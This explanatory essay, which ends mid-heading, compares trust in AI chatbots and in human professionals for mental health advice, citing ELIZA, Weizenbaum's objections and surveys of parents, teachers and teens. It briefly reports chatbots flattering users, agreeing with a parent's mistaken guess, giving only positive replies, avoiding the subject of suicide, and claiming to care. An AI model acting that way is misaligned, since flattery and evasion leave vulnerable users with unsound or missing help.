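# Trust in AI and in human professionals for mental health advice, and the objection that AI lacks a human touch

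## What does it mean to trust an AI or a psychologist with an emotional problem?

People who are sad, anxious or in crisis mostly turn to family and friends, and some go to a professional. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many have also described their problems to a chatbot. Researchers have followed with surveys and experiments that ask whom people trust for this kind of help. A recurring objection is that AI should not give emotional support because it lacks the "human touch", something only a person has. People differ in what they mean by this, and researchers define "trust" in different ways, so both terms need defining first.

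### Who gives the advice

A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a conversational AI that can do tasks like drafting emails and explaining tax forms, and was not built for mental health care. Developers tune these systems partly on which replies people like better, which is one source of sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with and flatter its user.

A mental health chatbot is a program built to provide emotional support or therapy through conversation. Older ones mostly choose from replies their designers wrote in advance. Newer ones often generate text with the same kind of model as ChatGPT, within limits their developers set.

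A human professional here means a psychologist, psychiatrist, counsellor or therapist with recognised training and, usually, a licence. A psychiatrist is a medical doctor and can prescribe drugs; a psychologist normally has a graduate degree and has practised under a senior colleague. The licence matters because the body that grants it can take it away. In supervision, a practitioner talks through cases with someone more experienced, who may catch a misjudgement. These safeguards vary in strength. British law, for instance, lets people call themselves counsellors without any particular qualification, so a parent who chooses a human counsellor may not be choosing a regulated one.

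### One sleepless child

Preferring a source of advice means ranking it above other options, even if it isn't available. Relying on a source means asking it for advice and acting on the answer. A mother whose 13-year-old son lies awake until three, snaps at everyone and won't say what is wrong might prefer to consult a child psychologist. But the first free appointment is seven weeks away, so at midnight she describes the problem to a chatbot. The next evening, she relies on its advice when she takes the phone out of her son's bedroom.

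Her reliance on the chatbot is weak evidence that she trusts it. Trust is the willingness to depend on a source's advice when a mistake would have consequences, and moving a phone carries almost no risk. She would have trusted the chatbot if she had cancelled the psychologist because it told her that bad sleep is normal at 13. She might also follow its advice on bedtimes but ignore it on whether her son is at risk of harming himself, so it makes little sense to ask whether she trusts "AI" without saying for what.

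Many surveys measure comfort rather than trust. Comfort is how a person feels about a use of AI, often one they have never tried. The mother may dislike the idea of an AI counselling her son and still open the chatbot again the next night.

Trust in a source is different from its reliability, which is how often its advice is sound and safe, judged by outcomes or expert standards rather than by whether the user likes it. The chatbot may reasonably suggest a fixed waking time and a quiet question about school. But if she writes that he is probably just gaming too much, it may agree with her when the real cause is bullying. The psychologist may uncover the bullying in twenty minutes, or may blame exam nerves and miss it too. So both her preference for the psychologist and her midnight reliance on the chatbot can be right or wrong. Trust is calibrated when it is high for reliable sources and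 low for unreliable ones.

### How researchers measure trust

The cheapest way to measure trust is a single survey question, such as "How comfortable would you be with an AI tool supporting your child's mental health?" Researchers can put it to thousands of people quickly, but each respondent has to imagine the tool. One may picture a crisis line without staff, while another pictures a homework app with a kind tone. Such a question also tends to leave out the alternative, and a parent's answer would surely depend on whether their child could see a psychologist tomorrow or in seven weeks.

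Attitude scales replace the single question with a set of statements, such as "I could depend on this advice", which people rate from, say, 1 to 5. The researcher averages the ratings to reduce the effect of any one statement's wording. Clinical researchers also use questionnaires to measure the therapeutic alliance, which is the bond between client and helper and their agreement on goals and tasks. But the statements in a scale can make assumptions about the adviser that don't clearly apply to a program. "This adviser has my interests at heart" has a clear meaning for a psychologist, but people who agree with it about a program may mean that it was polite, that they trust the company, or nothing definite.

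Other studies show people written replies to a written problem and ask them to rate perceived empathy, which is how understood and cared for a reply makes its reader feel, whoever or whatever wrote it. In a blind rating, readers aren't told whether a person or an AI wrote the reply. Researchers can also keep the text fixed and change only the stated author. Suppose the same reply averages 4.2 out of 5 when readers think a psychologist wrote it and 3.8 when they think an AI did. The gap of 0.4 is the AI label effect, the change in how people judge a reply when they are told it came from an AI. These studies have two weaknesses as evidence about trust with an emotional problem. The readers are usually not the people who have the problem, and a page of text leaves out most of what a professional does in person, including staying quiet.

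Finally, researchers can observe people's choices, by counting how many use a chatbot or by having participants in an experiment pick which adviser's suggestion to take. Choices are harder to fake than opinions, but they are hard to interpret, because price, opening hours and embarrassment all lead people to use a chatbot without making them trust it more. A log of the mother's midnight conversation would show that she used a chatbot, but not that she was waiting for an appointment.

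### ELIZA and the first plan for computer therapy

The argument about machines and emotional help began sixty years ago with ELIZA, a program by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The program scanned each sentence the user typed from left to right for keywords in its dictionary (Weizenbaum, 1966). If keywords had ranks, it used the highest-ranking one, whose rules split the sentence into pieces and rearranged some of them into a reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", the program found "you" and "me", kept the words between them, and printed "What makes you think I hate you". It would have handled any other verb the same way. When it found no keyword, it printed a stock remark or reused something from earlier in the conversation.

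The best-known set of rules, DOCTOR, imitated a therapist in the style of Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who encouraged clients to do most of the talking. Weizenbaum chose this style because patients assume that a psychiatrist's questions have a purpose. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient does not conclude that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum stressed that it is the speaker who makes this assumption, which helps the speaker to "maintain his sense of being heard and understood". He added that this impression may be an illusion with a human listener too.

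ELIZA's later fame has obscured its original purpose. eMHIC's *Can A.I. Treat Mental Illness?*, a piece on the site of an international digital mental health network, describes the program as satire. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues from the title of Weizenbaum's 1966 paper and a rediscovered manuscript that he wanted a platform for research on how people interpret and misinterpret conversations with a machine. In Shrager's view, therapy was a convenient setting for that research.

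People took ELIZA for more than a simple program. Smithsonian Magazine retells Weizenbaum's recollection that his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could continue her conversation with it in private. He was startled by how quickly users became emotionally involved, and the habit of reading human understanding into a program's output is now called the "ELIZA effect". These anecdotes about a handful of people show that someone will rely on a very simple program enough to confide in it, but not whether confiding helped.

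Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who had advised Weizenbaum on his earlier programming work, proposed treating patients by computer in *A computer method of psychotherapy* (Colby, Watt and Gilbert, 1966). He and his coauthors had in mind a system that could handle "several hundred patients an hour" (quoted by eMHIC), with the human therapist helping to design and run it. Colby's reason was that therapists were scarce. Patients in state psychiatric hospitals were lucky to see one once a month, according to *The Promise of the Doctor Program* (McCorduck, 2020), a memoir by a writer who worked at Stanford at the time. McCorduck watched a visiting Soviet computer scientist, Andrei Yershov, use Colby's program. When it printed a request to hear about his family, he typed out private worries about his wife and children, though he knew it was a machine.

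Colby and Weizenbaum fell out, partly over credit for the program and partly over the idea of machine therapy. Weizenbaum thought humans should listen to the troubles of other humans. Colby replied that no humans were available, and asked whether patients should therefore stay in anguish. He answered the charge that machine therapy dehumanizes people by saying that crowding thousands of them into hospitals had already done so. McCorduck sided with Colby. 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect* reports that Colby later produced a program called "Overcoming Depression".

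### Weizenbaum's objection

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum accepted that computers can make psychiatric judgments, and may sometimes reach correct ones, but argued that "they ought not be given such tasks" (quoted in Berry's *The Limits of Computation*, 2023). *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (Front Porch Republic, 2025) quotes the line that sums up his reason: "Respect, understanding, and love are not technical problems."

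John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", reviewed Weizenbaum's book and could see no objection to machine therapy if it cured people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) answered that prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain, also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what harm it did. He argued that machine therapy would spread an image of human beings that would damage the whole culture, and would lead patients to see themselves as mere objects. A researcher could check the claim about patients by asking them, but Weizenbaum offered no data for it and called it a fear. He also wanted "cure" to mean much more than relief from symptoms, so a trial that showed better sleep or a lighter mood would not have changed his mind.

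In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Bruce Buchanan, another Stanford computer scientist, restated the book's argument in numbered steps. As he presents it, treating people as less than whole persons is wrong, and computers can never fully understand human problems because some experience cannot be put into language. Weizenbaum's conclusion is that it is wrong to give computers tasks that need understanding and empathy. The first premise is moral and the second is factual. Buchanan doubted that the moral rule was easy to apply, since we sometimes want to be anonymous, as when we vote. He also pointed out that, taken to the extreme, the argument would favour the worst human decision maker over the best possible program.

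The problem is the word "fully", since no psychologist fully understands a 13-year-old either. Weizenbaum (1967) himself argued in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that absolute understanding is impossible for humans and machines alike, and that how much is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation. By that standard, the useful question is whether a program understands enough to help with this boy's sleep, which should be settled with evidence.

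### Four claims in one phrase

The "human touch" objection contains at least four separate claims. A person can accept one and reject the rest, and evidence against one does not refute the others.

The objection that AI cannot perceive enough is an empirical claim. ELIZA used one phrase from a typed message and ignored the rest. A psychologist in the room can observe face, voice, posture, gaze, silence and behaviour as well as words. A boy may look at the floor whenever his father speaks, and his mother may never think to type that. Weizenbaum made the stronger claim that some knowledge requires a human body and a life among people who treat you as human. Even if he was right, we would still need evidence that advice is worse without that knowledge, and by how much.

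The objection that AI does not care has empirical, philosophical and moral parts. Researchers can measure perceived empathy, and ELIZA's users evidently felt listened to. Whether anything in the machine cares is a philosophical question that readers' scores cannot answer. The moral part is Weizenbaum's worry, as Berry explains it, about a pretence of sympathy. Someone who shares that worry can agree that the replies feel warm and object to them for that reason.

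**Help fails without a person.** This is also an empirical claim, and it depends heavily on what the program is compared with. If it means that a program helps less than a good therapist does, Colby could have agreed and still built his system. To undermine his case, it would have to mean that a program is no better than no help, or that it does harm, because most of his patients were getting no help.

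**AI cannot answer for harm.** This claim is mainly moral, with a substantial legal part. In a 1972 passage that Berry quotes, Weizenbaum warned that "no human is any longer responsible" for a machine's output, which leaves people with no basis for challenging it. If the psychologist overlooks signs that the boy is in danger, his mother can complain to the licensing body, and the psychologist may lose the right to practise. If the chatbot's reply overlooks them, she has to deal with a company and its terms of use. Legislators can make the company pay, but whether paying amounts to answering for what happened to her son is a moral question that no experiment will settle.

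## How do parents compare AI with a human professional for their own child?

In a November 2025 survey of 572 US parents with at least one child aged 5 to 17, 76% were "not comfortable at all" or "not too comfortable" with AI-powered treatment for their children, and about 24% were somewhat or very comfortable. Rosemary Martoma, an instructor in paediatrics at Harvard Medical School, and her colleagues conducted the survey and published the results a year later in *JAMA Pediatrics*. Powell (2026) reported them for Harvard's news service in *Mental health chatbots for kids?*.

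The parents' main concerns were whether the AI would diagnose accurately and how much empathy it would express. They also wanted a medical professional to recommend the therapy and wanted a guarantee of privacy and confidentiality. Cost, flexible scheduling and the wait for an appointment mattered less to them.

Only the concern about empathy clearly belongs to the "human touch" objection. A parent who refuses AI because she doubts its accuracy could change her mind after a good trial. A professional's recommendation would let parents rely on someone else's judgement about a tool they can't test themselves, but they may have to wait for that recommendation. In its *Policy Statement on the Role of AI*, the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry calls the use of AI in children's mental health care "still in its infancy".

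The low ranking of waiting time is some evidence against Kenneth Colby's argument that the shortage of therapists justifies using a computer program. Therapists are still in short supply, and Powell cites a report by the Association for Behavioral Healthcare which found that young patients waited an average of four months for a first assessment, therapy or help with prescriptions. But most of the 572 parents were probably not waiting for care, and a parent whose child is well can put accuracy first.

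Martoma's team also found that the more comfortable parents tended to accept AI-led therapy for themselves and to expect AI to perform about as well as human professionals or better. Parents whose child had received behavioural therapy in the past year were also more comfortable. Everyday use of chatbots, by the parent or the child, made no difference. That makes sense, since someone who drafts emails with ChatGPT mostly learns how good it is at emails. The link with past therapy is harder to explain. These parents may know how long the waiting lists are, or they may have seen that some of therapy consists of exercises that a program could lead. Or their child's problem may be severe enough that they would try almost anything. The survey data don't distinguish between these explanations.

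### Emotional support compared with other uses

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 1,458 parents of 13- to 17-year-olds, along with one teenager from each household, in September and October 2025 (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *How Teens Use and View AI*). It asked the parents whether they would be okay with their teen using a chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Character.ai, for each of eight purposes.

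| Use of a chatbot by their teen | OK | Not OK | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 79% | 6% | 11% |
| Fun or entertainment | 69% | 11% | 16% |
| Creating or editing images or videos | 66% | 14% | 15% |
| Summarising an article, book or video | 64% | 19% | 13% |
| Help with schoolwork | 58% | 23% | 15% |
| Getting news | 50% | 24% | 21% |
| Casual conversation | 28% | 45% | 23% |
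| Emotional support or advice | 18% | 58% | 20% |

The remaining 4% or so had not heard of chatbots. Nearly eight in ten parents accepted them for looking things up, and emotional support was the only use that a majority refused.

The two surveys agree more closely than Pew's 18% and Martoma's 24% suggest. A fifth of Pew's parents answered "not sure", while the two shares in Martoma's survey add up to 100%. Among the Pew parents who took a side, 24% (18 out of every 76) were in favour, the same share as in Martoma's survey. The match is partly coincidence, because Pew asked about emotional support for teenagers and Martoma asked about treatment for children from the age of five.

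Answers to questions like these can be unreliable. In *Parents' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Supported Pediatric Healthcare Services*, a study of 71 parents, 60.6% did not support using AI in hospitals, yet 73.2% would accept AI robots for procedures on children. Although 70.4% said such robots could increase their confidence, 62% said they would reduce it, so at least 23 parents must have agreed with both statements. Four in five said they did not know enough about AI. Pew and Martoma had far larger samples but also measured comfort.

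Parents don't trust every human with a child's mental health either. *Robust Parental Preferences in Mental Health Screening in Youth* surveyed 972 parents online in the United States, Britain, Canada and other countries, and 93% wanted regular mental health screening for their child. While 89.7% were willing to discuss the results with physicians and 76.4% with psychologists, fewer were willing to do so with teachers (42.6% in the United States and 61.7% in Britain), and only 5% with general office staff. These figures aren't directly comparable to Pew's 18%, because talking about a screening result is a smaller step than accepting treatment.

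### Why are the poorest parents more open?

Among parents with a household income under $30,000 a year, 30% would be OK with their teen getting emotional support from a chatbot, compared with 16% of those with incomes between $30,000 and $75,000 and 18% of those with higher incomes. Acceptance of teens using chatbots to search for information rose with income, from 67% to 70% to 83% across the same groups.

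For emotional support, the share is higher in the lowest group than in the middle and upper groups, which barely differ from each other. McClain and colleagues describe this as a reversed pattern, but only the lowest group stands out. That group contained only 300 parents, so its margin of error is 7.2 percentage points and its true share could be as low as 23%. This is still just above the range for the other two groups, so the difference is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

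Pew doesn't explain why lower-income parents were more open to emotional support from a chatbot. The obvious guess is that these families have the least access to a professional, so they compare the chatbot with no help at all. General enthusiasm for AI can't explain the difference, since the same parents were the least willing to accept chatbots for information, entertainment or images. Race may account for part of it, since Black parents were more open to emotional support from a chatbot (27%) than Hispanic parents (18%) or White parents (17%). The published figures don't break down the results by race and income together. Martoma's finding that cost ranks low doesn't rule out the guess about access, because a national average can hide a minority for whom cost comes first. To test that guess, researchers would have to ask the same parents what other help their child could get.

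Parents' permission may matter less than these percentages suggest. In Pew's survey, 51% of parents said their teen used chatbots, while 64% of teens said they did, and 12% of the teens had asked one for emotional support or advice. A later survey, in RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), found that 19.2% of 12- to 21-year-olds had sought such help from a chatbot, and most of those who had done so had told nobody. Parents in the lowest income group were the most open to emotional support from a chatbot, but they were also less likely to have ever talked with their teen about chatbots (43%, compared with 56% in the highest income group).

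### Rating advice without knowing who wrote it

One experiment seems to contradict the surveys. Leslie-Miller, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *The critical need for expert oversight of ChatGPT*, first asked 116 parents what they intended to do about several child health topics. The parents then read texts on these topics, some written by a human expert and others by ChatGPT under an expert's supervision, from prompts the researchers had carefully designed. Parents rated each text's morality, trustworthiness, expertise and accuracy, and how likely they would be to rely on it.

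The researchers found "little distinction" between the two kinds of text. Where the ratings differed, parents rated ChatGPT as more trustworthy and accurate, and said they would be more likely to rely on it. The ChatGPT texts could also change what parents intended to do about medication, sleep and diet.

In a press release, Lynch's *Study* (2024), the University of Kansas said the result showed that parents trust AI more than health care professionals "when the author is unknown". The Independent's headline, *Parents are putting more trust into ChatGPT than actual doctors, study finds*, omitted that condition, as did Fox News's statement that parents "are turning to AI more than human health care professionals".

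The parents in the study read texts the researchers gave them without knowing who had written each one, so they could judge only the writing, not whether to trust AI over a professional. They didn't seek advice from AI themselves, and they couldn't ask the "actual doctors" of the headline a question or have them look at a child. In most comparisons, the AI and professional texts came out about the same.

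The expert's supervision also matters. Lynch quotes Leslie-Miller as saying that some early versions of the AI's output contained incorrect information, and a parent using a chatbot alone has no expert to catch such errors. The study began soon after ChatGPT's release, so it is a poor guide to how accurate current models are. Its texts covered medication, sleep and diet, including infant sleep training. A parent can test a bedtime routine for a week, but it is harder to decide whether a withdrawn boy needs a therapist, and the study did not ask participants to do that.

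The experiment shows that parents can learn little about a text's source or accuracy by reading it. Parents in Martoma's study were most concerned about accuracy, and here parents rated supervised AI text at least as accurate as an expert's. Plausible but wrong advice might have scored well too, so the wish for a professional's recommendation seems sensible. The study's design excludes the AI label effect, so it can't show whether parents would have rated the same texts as highly with "written by ChatGPT" at the top.

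### Preparing for an appointment or making the decision

Parents who already use chatbots for their children mostly describe giving them a limited role. Erol and Erol (2026), in *Is it a Reliable Guide or a Source to be Approached*, collected written answers from 30 parents in Türkiye who had children up to age three and had used a chatbot for questions about them. One parent used a chatbot to interpret an ultrasound and test results "until my doctor's appointment". Another wrote that even if the answers were very good, "I would definitely ask a human". A third preferred to make the final decision with healthcare professionals.

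A few parents gave the chatbot more authority. "I implement the responses it gives," one wrote. Another recalled that parents used to take their children to the doctor for the smallest things and now ask AI directly, which saves time and money. Erol and Erol say that fewer parents applied the answers directly than filtered them through their own knowledge of the child. Yet their summary lists four parents who applied the answers directly and three who filtered them, so it is unclear how common either habit is. The sample is also narrow, since parents were recruited by word of mouth, 25 of the 30 had been to university, and the study excluded anyone who avoids AI.

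Some of these parents asked for something close to emotional help, though for themselves rather than their child. One had shouted at their child and asked the chatbot how to respond better. Another asked what to do about a crying fit in a supermarket, and the chatbot suggested making the boy feel safe and waiting with him until he calmed down. Several said that using AI lowered their anxiety. Others found it "very robotic" emotionally, or complained that its answers were too general to fit a particular child. The second complaint is about the quality of the advice, and could also apply to a human professional who barely knows the child.

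*Between Hope and Skepticism* (Shamsi, Namnabati and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews conducted in 2024 with 20 parents of children with chronic illnesses, such as diabetes, asthma and epilepsy, and 15 health workers in rural districts of Isfahan Province in Iran. Families there struggle to reach specialists and pay heavily for care, and many mothers feel isolated. Parents and health workers saw uses for AI in predicting symptoms, giving guidance in emergencies and supporting remote consultations that would save a journey. The shortage of specialists made AI attractive to these families as a way to reach people, but the parents were sceptical of AI that makes decisions on its own. The researchers recommend building AI into the work of the *Behvarz*, the community health workers who already visit these villages.

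Parents elsewhere choose between AI and professionals in much the same way. In *Experiences of Primiparous Mothers Using ChatGPT for Breastfeeding and Infant Care*, first-time mothers asked ChatGPT routine questions but preferred a professional when a problem was serious, uncertain or medically complex. Opening hours also play a part, since *Behvarz* visits and clinic appointments happen in the daytime. In *Real-World Use and Expert-Guided Optimization of a Large Language Model*, an analysis of a public AI assistant for child health, a substantial proportion of the questions came in when clinics were closed.

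All four studies are about general child care or physical illness, and the rule these parents follow, taking small problems to the chatbot and serious ones to a professional, works poorly for emotional problems. The rule works only when a parent can tell which problems are serious. A thermometer helps her do that with a fever, but when a child is sad or angry, making that judgment is much of the professional's job. The mother of the sleepless 13-year-old could follow the rule, treat his sleep as a small problem, and never reach the psychologist who might have found out about the bullying.

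### Parents and adolescents want different chatbots

Parents and their children can also disagree about how a chatbot should talk. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, recruited 284 parent-child pairs in the United States, with children aged 11 to 15. Everyone read the same two short conversations between a student and a chatbot, in random order. In both, the student is upset because classmates have ignored their ideas for a group project, and the chatbot encourages them to speak up. The researchers generated the texts with GPT-4.5 and matched them closely in length (175 and 179 words).

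The two versions differ in style. In the relational version, the chatbot speaks as "I" and offers a bond, saying "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." In the transparent version, it stays kind but says that AI has no feelings, and it talks about what many students go through. The researchers asked the adolescents which chatbot they preferred for themselves, and the parents which they preferred for their child.

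Adolescents more often chose the relational chatbot. Parents were more likely than adolescents to choose the transparent one, as the researchers had predicted. On scales from 1 to 5, adolescents rated the relational chatbot 3.95 for trust and the transparent one 3.64. The gap was wider for how human the chatbot seemed (4.03 against 3.30) and for emotional closeness (3.62 against 2.83). Kim and colleagues conclude that adolescents found the two about equally helpful, but their published averages for helpfulness, 4.29 and 3.88, fit that conclusion poorly because they differ more than the averages for trust.

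Parents may doubt that a chatbot has any empathy to express, which would reconcile their choice with Martoma's survey, where a lack of empathy was one of parents' chief concerns. A program that says "I care" would not ease that concern, and it might add the worry that their child will believe it. Weizenbaum similarly objected to a pretence of sympathy. This explanation goes beyond the experiment, which compared two chatbots and offered no human professional. Only 16 of the 284 parents wanted neither chatbot for their child, but these were not typical parents. All but one had used an AI chatbot, and about half had used a companion app, a program that plays the part of a friend. Reading ten lines about a group project is also very different from months of private conversation.

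*Emotional Intelligence and Adolescents' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Piombo, La Grutta and colleagues, 2025) compared the generations' trust more directly, using questionnaires given to 170 adolescents aged 13 to 17 and 175 parents in southern Italy. About 22% of the adolescents asked AI for advice on how to behave at least sometimes, compared with 12% of the parents. Asked how often they thought AI could give better advice than their family, 15% of adolescents answered "often" or "very often", against 4% of parents. The statistical effects were small, and two thirds of the adolescents answered "never" or "rarely". The two generations did not differ clearly on whether AI gives better advice than friends. The paper also reports that adolescents have more faith in the accuracy of AI's information, but the printed answers to that question show the opposite. They are also almost identical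 to the answers to another question, which suggests a copying error, so the finding is not safe to rely on.

In both studies, the adolescents most drawn to chatbots had weaker family relationships. In the American experiment, those who preferred the relational style had poorer relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than the others. In Italy, the researchers could match 47 adolescents with their own parents, and they sorted these adolescents into two groups. The 38% who asked AI for advice most and trusted it most felt less supported by their families, and their parents were more inclined to strict control with little discussion. Neither study followed anyone over time, so a lack of family support may lead adolescents to use chatbots, or anxiety may make home and school harder for them and a chatbot's warmth more appealing. In either case, these adolescents are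 the least likely to have a parent who knows what they ask the chatbot.

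## What do teachers and pupils think of AI support, and do young people use it anyway?

After parents, school staff are the adults most likely to notice that a child is struggling, but schools are short of people to help. Edutopia's *Schools Try AI as Student Mental Health Needs Surge* (2025) reports that the US averaged one school counsellor for every 376 students in 2023–24, while the American School Counselor Association recommends one for every 250. School staff therefore have reasons both to want a chatbot's help and to worry about it.

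### What school staff fear and what they accept

*Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports a survey of 806 teachers about the 2024–25 school year by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit that campaigns for civil rights online. Asked about students who regularly hold conversations with AI, teachers worried most that these students would not question what the AI told them (71%) and that their academic skills would weaken (also 71%). Smaller majorities worried that interpersonal skills such as empathy would suffer (61%) and that AI would replace students' relationships with teachers and other adults at school (53%). Fewer worried that AI would push students towards harmful activities such as self-harm (43%) or that students would become emotionally attached to it (39%).

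Oddly, more teachers worried about being replaced than about self-harm. They may have been judging how likely each outcome was, and self-harm is rarer. Parents gave similar answers to the same list.

Other surveys of staff are less informative. Linewize, a digital safety company with an interest in the result, surveyed 353 US school staff, and 60% said students confide in AI instead of teachers, counsellors or parents, according to EMARKETER's *AI chatbots are becoming a go-to support tool for students*. Staff also have limited ways of knowing this, because most young people who ask a chatbot for this kind of help tell nobody. The Center Square's *Survey* reports that half of the 760 educators surveyed by Arkansas State University called the existing safeguards for students insufficient. Their views on AI in education in general were split, with 30% positive and 41% negative.

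Staff seem most comfortable with AI that helps them prepare. Edutopia describes how Alicia Wilson, who directs social work for a group of New York schools, used a program called Lenny to draft a lesson on how a nine-year-old's classmates could welcome her back after she lost her home in a fire. Brytnee Peacock, a school psychologist in California, had doubts about the same program because "these are things that we are trained to do". She now prepares material for a group in an hour and a half instead of 16 hours. The children do not talk to the AI in either case. Both women are satisfied users in an article about the product. In EdSurge's *School Counselors Worry About Students' Misguided Use of Social Media* (2025), a school counsellor named Kemble, who also uses AI, says she sees real hesitancy among counsellors and teachers.

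Some schools go further and give students a mental health service they can message. *Mental Health Apps for Students Are Growing* (Prothero, 2026) reports on tests of two such services by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of technology, and a Stanford University laboratory. With Alongside, students chat with an AI, and the app alerts school counsellors and administrators when a high-risk topic comes up. It also switches the chat off after 60 messages in under three hours. With Sonar, students text human coaches, and AI suggests replies and flags concerns. The testers rated Alongside's risk as low and Sonar's as minimal, though Alongside struggled to spot signs of eating disorders. They rated an app that teenagers can download themselves "unacceptable", but its maker objected that they had tested the adult version.

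### Whom would a teacher refer a pupil to?

None of these surveys put that question to teachers. RAND, a US research organisation, runs large standing panels of teachers and principals, but its published questions on AI concern teaching and school guidance. In RAND's 2023–24 survey, 18% of principals said their school or district had given any guidance on AI.

The surveys cover teachers' fears about AI but not what they would choose instead. They also group teachers with principals and counsellors, whose views may differ, since a counsellor with 376 students knows how many of them she has no time to see. A better question would describe a particular pupil, such as a 13-year-old who sleeps badly and won't say why, and state that the counsellor has no free appointment for three weeks. Teachers would then choose between waiting, calling his parents, offering a chatbot the school supplies and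 suggesting ChatGPT. Without such answers, nobody can say whether teachers would still have the same worries when there are few alternatives.

Teachers have had little preparation for the pupils who already use chatbots. Only 11% told Laird and colleagues that their training had covered what to do if a student's use of AI seemed to harm their well-being. When teenagers and teachers discuss AI, they most often talk about when students may use it for schoolwork, according to a Common Sense Media survey reported by Education Week (2026).

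In November 2026 a British minister, Paul Waugh, opposed the use of AI chatbots in schools, as reported in Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026). A school ban would presumably leave most of students' personal conversations with AI untouched, because in the American survey only 31% of students who talked to AI for personal reasons did so on a device, tool or software from their school.

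### What 69 Hong Kong pupils wrote

*Exploring Student Perceptions of Generative AI Therapists and Their Benefits and Challenges* (Chan and Tse, 2026) analyses written answers from 69 secondary school pupils in Hong Kong, aged 13 to 17, to the question "Would you open up to an AI chatbot therapist?" The pupils were taking an online course on AI. Before answering, they watched a short video on AI and mental health and sent emotional messages to chatbots such as ChatGPT. An earlier analysis of the same answers, *AI as the Therapist* (Chan, 2025), adds that the pupils had a year to work with chatbots and built a simple one themselves.

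| Position on an AI therapist | Pupils |
|---|---|
| Full support | 18 |
| For minor matters only | 16 |
| Unsure, or depends on circumstances | 5 |
| Opposed | 28 |
| Not stated | 2 |

Opponents were the largest group, but 34 of the 69 would use an AI therapist for something. Those who would use one for minor matters were thinking of venting anger or getting a little comfort.

Supporters most often mentioned that a chatbot is available at any hour. They also liked its low cost and anonymity, and that it has no "mood swings or off days". One wrote that talking to a chatbot "doesn't bother anyone", so people can bring it even trivial problems. Some saw it as a way to build the courage to talk to a person.

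The pupils raised all four claims in the "human touch" objection. Several wrote that therapy depends on body language, eye contact and other subtle cues, which ChatGPT lacked. One asked whether AI can identify "hidden emotions that is beyond what the person types in the chat". The pupils also noted that the user has to supply background such as family, culture and friendships, a difficulty that a camera would not remove. One argued that human therapists are better at empathy because they may have lived through something similar. Others thought clients feel safer with a person, and one asked who would be responsible if a client's information leaked.

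Two pupils complained about chatbots they had tried. One found that AI avoids the subject of suicide and "doesn't really answer you". Another described heartbreak to ChatGPT and noticed that "whatever I said it would only give me positive reply and advice". The second complaint resembles the one about sycophancy, and a human friend can also be too agreeable. Fears about privacy, over-reliance and wrong advice have little to do with human touch, and better rules or better software could ease them.

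The 69 pupils were volunteers on an AI course, not a representative sample of Hong Kong's pupils, and Chan and Tse don't report how many gave each reason. But these pupils had tried what they were judging, unlike most parents in the surveys on comfort.

### How many young people ask a chatbot?

RAND's figure of 19.2% comes from *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), a nationally representative survey of 1,009 young people in November 2025. It is the share who had asked a chatbot for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The share in a similar, earlier survey was 13.1%. RAND dates that survey to a year earlier, but *Around 1 In 5 Young People Use AI Chatbots*, from AAPP, an association of psychiatric pharmacists, places it in early 2025, which would make the rise faster. Chatbots now reach about as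 many young people as professional counselling, which 19.8% had received, but these figures count someone who asked a chatbot one question the same as someone who had a year of weekly counselling.

Among those who had asked, 42.8% did so at least monthly and 91.7% called the advice somewhat or very helpful, although the researchers note that flattery may explain part of that rating. These percentages come from only about 190 people, so each could be off by several percentage points.

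Other estimates differ widely. Sandle's *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (2026) reports the lowest, from England. Myers, Kouros and colleagues surveyed 2,458 students on eight school campuses in late 2025 for *Adolescents' Use of AI Chatbots for Social, Emotional and Mental Health Support* (2026). Times Higher Education's *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help* (2026) reports the estimate for students in a University of Bath study.

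| Who | What researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adolescents in England (Sandle) | Turned to a chatbot for mental health support | nearly 3% |
| US teenagers, 13–17 (Pew) | Asked a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| US youth, 12–21 (McBain and colleagues) | Asked when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| School students, 11–18 (Myers and colleagues) | Shared mental health concerns with AI | 21% |
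| Students in the Bath study (Times Higher Education) | Turned to a chatbot for mental health help | one in four |
| US teenagers (Prothero) | Used an AI mental health app | three in ten |
| US students (Laird and colleagues) | They or a friend got mental health support from AI | 42% |

Much of the spread comes from differences in what the surveys asked. The 42% is the least useful figure, because one user with ten friends can produce eleven positive answers. Feeling "stressed" before an exam is also a much lower threshold than seeking mental health support. Age matters too, since in the RAND survey the odds of having asked a chatbot were 3.65 times as high for people aged 18 to 21 as for those aged 12 to 14, after adjustment for sex, region and other characteristics. Pew's lower figure for teenagers is therefore compatible with RAND's. The English figure is harder to reconcile with the rest.

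People who say they distrust AI may use it anyway. In the school survey by Myers and colleagues, girls were less optimistic and more pessimistic about AI than boys, yet they more often used it to share mental health concerns. Girls may have more such concerns, or be more willing to share them with anyone. McBain and colleagues also found that females had about twice the odds of use.

None of these researchers asked young people for their opinion and then followed what the same people did. The Hong Kong answers suggest that opinion and use may conflict less than they appear to. A pupil can reject an AI therapist and still ask ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam, and 16 of the 69 made roughly that distinction. It works only if the pupil can tell which matters are minor, as with the parents who sort medical questions this way.

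### Easy to talk to

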